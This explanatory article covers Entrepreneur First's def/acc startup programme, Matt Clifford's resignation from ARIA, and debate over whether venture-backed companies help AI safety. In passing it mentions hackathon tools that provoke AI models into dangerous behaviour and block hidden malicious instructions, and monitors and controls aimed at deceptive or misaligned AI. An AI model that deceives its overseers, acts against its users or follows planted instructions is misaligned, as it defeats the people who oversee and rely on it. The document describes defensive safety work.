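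The move led Clifford to resign as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Officials had known about it since 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August, including that he would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic, according to a letter to Parliament from the science minister, McDonald (2026). The appointment became public on 2 September. An MP then raised a conflict of interest, and Clifford announced his resignation on 7 September (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). He said he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work, while the Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, thought the facts could support either version. McDonald agreed that Clifford could stay until 6 November for an orderly handover, with no new partnerships between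 ARIA and Anthropic in the meantime.

If EF runs another def/acc cohort, someone other than Clifford will probably have to lead it. He had only one day a week for EF even before he joined Anthropic, and as its leader he would now be choosing and advising startups that might want to sell to Anthropic.

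## How people in AI safety have judged the programme

The most direct verdict on def/acc from anyone in AI safety is a single sentence in a directory for founders on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. Leong (2025), who first posted the directory that April as *AI Safety & Entrepreneurship v1.0*, expected the programme to produce many kinds of startup. According to the version on LessWrong, some may help reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects). Others may make autonomous weapons or medical diagnostic software, which generally won't increase that risk but may not reduce it either.

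This is a guess based on the programme's theme, not a review of its companies. The entry still called def/acc "a new program" in October 2026, two years after the participants started. *AI Safety & Entrepreneurship* listed def/acc first among the incubators in its September 2025 version. A year later, def/acc was at the end of the page, roughly where the older version had a "Dustbin" for things that no longer existed. An editor may have noticed that no second cohort had appeared. But the page still recommended EF to founders as "a decent alternative", giving def/acc as the reason.

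The two examples are debatable. Autonomous weapons might well increase existential risk, if Buterin was right to fear robot armies. Diagnostic software might help prevent extinction if it spots an unknown virus early, but not if it only reads mammograms. Still, the complaint about breadth is fair. Clifford wrote at the launch that def/acc "isn't (just) about technology for the military", which implies that military technology was part of it. Clifford's website now describes the programme more narrowly, as being for founders who want a future with powerful AI to go well.

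Other direct comments are more favourable and even shorter. Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, lists def/acc among six incubators that understand AI safety. Kidd, who helped build the training programme MATS, advised people to apply a year after def/acc's only known cohort had started.

A member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, mentions def/acc in *The case for AGI safety products*. The essay proposes that funders give researchers six months of support to find out whether their work could become a product. The money would then become an investment or a donation. The essay lists def/acc as one of four programmes that almost do this. The comparison is reasonable, since EF let people who founded nothing keep their stipends, but EF presumably had little more to offer anyone who decided to start a charity.

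None of these writers discusses a def/acc company, but at least one company has made its link to the programme public. TamperSec, a hardware security company, names EF's def/acc among its supporters in Catalyze's *Introducing 11 new AI safety organizations*. TamperSec's founder, Jonathan Happel, began working on it full-time in September 2024, just as the cohort started. He doesn't say whether EF invested or only paid a stipend.

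At least one def/acc company, TamperSec, aimed directly at the risks that worry people on LessWrong. It is building a box that fits existing AI servers. If someone tampers with the hardware, even at the scale of nanometres, the box erases a secret key that the hardware needs to prove it is genuine. This could protect a company's AI model from thieves. It would also make regulation easier. Governments could use the box to help check that their rivals are obeying an AI treaty, and Buterin's emergency limit on computing power would need something similar, because otherwise owners might disable the chip that enforces it.

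### The interns' hackathon

The wiki's doubt is part of a bigger dispute about whether companies that depend on investors can serve AI safety at all. In their account of the hackathon at EF, Prince and Josh argued that such companies can. Prince (2025) had advertised the event in *AI Security Hackathon* for 6 September 2025. They chose "security" over "safety" to broaden the event's appeal.

More than 160 people registered for about 30 places, and the interns interviewed the most promising ones to find potential founders. A dozen teams then worked for over 12 hours. Each had to build something that both contributed to AI safety and was venture-scalable, meaning able to grow as fast and as large as venture investors need. Three teams shared £2,000 in prizes:

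- **Crux** converted software from C and C++, older languages that make certain security mistakes easy, into the safer language Rust.
- **Socrates** automatically invented conversations to provoke an AI model into dangerous behaviour.
- **SecureMCP** protected AI tools against hidden malicious instructions and leaks of personal information.

The winner had perhaps the clearest market and the least to do with how AI systems behave. Many companies have old C code, whether or not they have thought about AI risk.

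BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI risk, paid most of the event's costs. Two smaller organisations, Workshop Labs and Geodesic Research, also sponsored it. The total was probably around £4,000, since the interns kept about £200 in reserve and put that at roughly 5% of the costs. Two people applied to EF straight afterwards, hoping to start AI security companies, so the event was a cheap way to find founders if either of them turned out to be good.

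BlueDot continued the theme with its *def/acc hackathon* (2025), which brought more than 70 people together in London that November, on the weekend when Prince and Josh had promised to hold a second event. The notice for a *Defensive Acceleration Hackathon* described def/acc as possibly one of the most important ways to manage AI risk. It called for defences against biological and cyber threats that AI makes worse, but no longer for missile defence.

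### Magnitude times direction

Prince and Josh argue that impact equals magnitude times direction. They say people in AI safety mostly try to get the direction right, for example by doing independent research that is clearly aimed at the problem. But a small project has a small effect however well it is aimed. Startups can attract huge amounts of money and talent, and their growth doesn't depend on donors' generosity.

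Under this formula, a charity with a magnitude of 1 and a direction of 0.9 has an impact of 0.9. A startup that grows 100 times larger but helps only slightly, with a direction of 0.1, has an impact of 10, or -10 if its direction turns out to be -0.1. With these invented numbers, the startup has a higher expected impact than the charity if it has more than about a 55% chance of helping. At 45%, it does harm on average. The formula is therefore a good argument for startups only if somebody can judge their direction better than chance. It also treats magnitude and direction as independent, while many critics think that growth itself changes a company's direction.

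The claim about money is easier to support. *AI safety needs startups* (Landes and Mawby, 2026) puts venture investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025. One young company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, which is comparable to what some of the largest AI safety funders give away in a year. Neither author is neutral, since Josh Landes (a different Josh) works at BlueDot and arranged its support for the interns' hackathon, and Lysander Mawby is building a safety company.

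They compare AI safety to preventing card fraud. A payment passes through a shop's terminal, a payment processor, a card network and a bank. The bank could in principle catch every fraud, but it is often easier to catch one earlier. An AI agent's actions also pass through several companies' software, and a startup can sell checks at those points even if it has no influence over how the big labs train their models. Governments can then require the checks, which would be very hard to do if nobody sold them.

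Prince and Josh also think that people in technical AI safety would make unusually good founders because they are ambitious, curious and willing to work on something strange. Kidd is less sure, because he thinks the people most alert to catastrophe tend to be sceptical and risk-averse, which is not what investors look for. The hackathon slightly supports Kidd's view. Despite the 160 registrations, the interns worried that they had set the bar too high and sent a burst of LinkedIn messages to find more people.

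Kidd still wants more founders. Applications to MATS from would-be researchers are growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of people in AI safety research jobs is growing only 1.25-fold. After three years at those rates, there would be nearly six times as many applicants but only about twice as many people in jobs. More founders are needed to start organisations that would employ the rest.

### Will the company stay on course?

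The Apollo essay favours safety companies, but it also gives the clearest account of how one can go wrong. Suppose a startup sells safety tests to AI labs, which would pay more for capability tests and training environments for their models. The founders can tell themselves that the extra revenue will fund more safety work, and they may be right. Asymmetric Security could face this temptation with its training scenarios. Rosenblatt, who runs AE Studio and wants more safety startups, grants that founders may come to optimise for what appeals to investors.

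It is unclear how often this happens. Thibodeau (2025) asked the question on LessWrong in *What makes an AI startup net positive for safety*, after going back and forth on it for three years. One commenter replied that every for-profit company started by safety-conscious people seemed to have done more harm than good, then narrowed the claim to companies building general frontier models. The narrower claim hardly applies to def/acc, because $250,000 is not enough to train a frontier model.

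Landes and Mawby faced a similar complaint. They answered in comments that Anthropic is the strongest example of a safety company that ended up speeding up AI, and that even Anthropic has used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. There are too few other cases to establish a pattern in either direction.

Another commenter, habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, thought almost all startups are good for the world simply because they solve people's problems, and that the harmful exceptions mostly try to build very powerful AI or speed up AI research. But habryka thought safety people are unusually likely to build exactly those things when they look for profit, because they know, unlike other founders, that these technologies may be coming soon. Habryka added that it is fairly easy to avoid harm but harder to be substantially good for AI safety. The wiki's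 complaint about def/acc is entirely about whether it does substantial good for AI safety.

Some founders try to protect their purpose legally. A commenter on *There should be more alignment driven startups* recommended the public benefit corporation, a form of company whose directors must consider a stated purpose alongside investors' returns. This gives directors a legal basis for turning down money but does not require them to do so. Another suggestion, in the comments on Thibodeau's essay, was to sell someone an option to buy the company for $1 billion. Any value above that would go to the option's holder, so the founders would have little reason to pursue it. EF might accept this, because a 6.4% stake in a $1 billion company is worth $64 million, but investors who count on a rare, very large success would probably refuse.

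### Missing customers and faster deployment

Some safety work has no buyer. The Apollo essay gives theoretical research and most work on AI governance as examples, and adds that other projects could make a modest profit without growing enough to attract investors. Even Ralston, who runs a fund for safety startups and used to be president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, says in *How profits can drive AI safety* that he thinks purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to deal with existential threats from misaligned AI.

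Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, is more hopeful. It says that most of the problems lie in the future and that people will pay for solutions once the problems hurt them. This reasoning works for fraud and leaked data but works badly for a catastrophe, because people might not survive the first one.

The Apollo essay tries to avoid this problem by looking for products that companies will pay for and that also help with AI safety. Companies already pay to control which staff and outsiders can reach their systems, and the same controls would restrict a misaligned AI. Likewise, a monitor that catches ordinary mistakes could later look for deliberate deception. The author admits that the approach depends almost entirely on whether lessons from such products carry over to much more powerful systems, and that building a product is mostly a distraction if they don't.

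The objection that seems hardest to answer is that safety products that work may speed up the use and development of AI. In reply to the Apollo essay, a developer thinking of building safety monitors pointed out that the monitors might really be "things that make AI more reliable" for business. Without them, companies might use AI less. A critic of Landes and Mawby went further, arguing that AI's mistakes play an important part in slowing its development and that fixing those mistakes would end this effect.

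The Apollo author agreed that good monitors would probably make AI products more useful, but thought their effect on the most advanced models would be tiny compared with that of the hundreds of people at the labs who improve them full-time. That is plausible for one startup but less so for a whole industry of them. Ralston hopes for such an industry and lists faster adoption of AI among its benefits.

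This objection applies much more to companies like Watertight AI than to makers of vaccines or air filters, because those products don't make anyone more willing to deploy an AI agent. Def/acc's breadth, which the wiki describes as a drawback, is therefore partly an advantage.

### Seldon Lab and Catalyze Impact

Founders can now choose from several programmes devoted to AI safety. One is Seldon Lab, a for-profit accelerator in San Francisco for startups in AI security and assurance. Companies in its first batch, including Andon Labs and Workshop Labs, raised more than $10 million between them and won contracts with Anthropic and xAI. Six teams presented at the second batch's demo day on 16 April 2026, according to its notice for the event.

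When Charbel-Raphael Segerie asked what difference Seldon had made to the first batch, its co-founder Esben Kran first cited blocking a predatory investor, who he thought might have had a 40% chance of destroying a company's mission within two years. He also credited Seldon with at least $565,000 of direct investment, Workshop Labs' successful round, and helping companies become public benefit corporations. Even Kran, a strong supporter of safety startups, considered an investor the biggest risk. Clifford offered founders no comparable protection in his launch essay.

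Catalyze Impact is a nonprofit that helps people start charities as well as companies. Its pilot, in London in the winter of 2024–25, drew over 200 applicants and produced 11 organisations. Catalyze Impact (2025) reports that participants either credited the pilot with making their organisation possible or estimated how much time it had saved them, which averaged 11 months. These are the founders' own assessments and may be generous, as people's views of a programme that has just helped them tend to be.

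At least five of the 11 were nonprofits or expected to be. One of them, More Light, protects people who speak out against AI labs, which venture investors seem very unlikely to fund. A focus on AI safety can still produce a wide range of projects. Another of the 11, Netholabs, records mouse brains in the hope of eventually emulating whole brains.

It is also hard to credit a startup's success to any one programme, because some startups attended more than one. TamperSec went through both Catalyze and def/acc, and Luthien, which builds systems to control AI models that might act against their users, went through Catalyze and then Seldon. Thibodeau was in the Catalyze pilot with a for-profit company that would automate safety research. By the time he wrote his essay, he was moving towards a nonprofit, Coordinal Research. Ronak Mehta, another founder from the pilot, published Coordinal's postmortem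 in May 2026.

Constellation, an AI safety centre in Berkeley, offers three to six founding teams six months of office space, hiring help and introductions to funders, and takes no equity. A founder who wants to make better air filters would have fitted def/acc, but has no obvious place at Constellation, Seldon or Catalyze.
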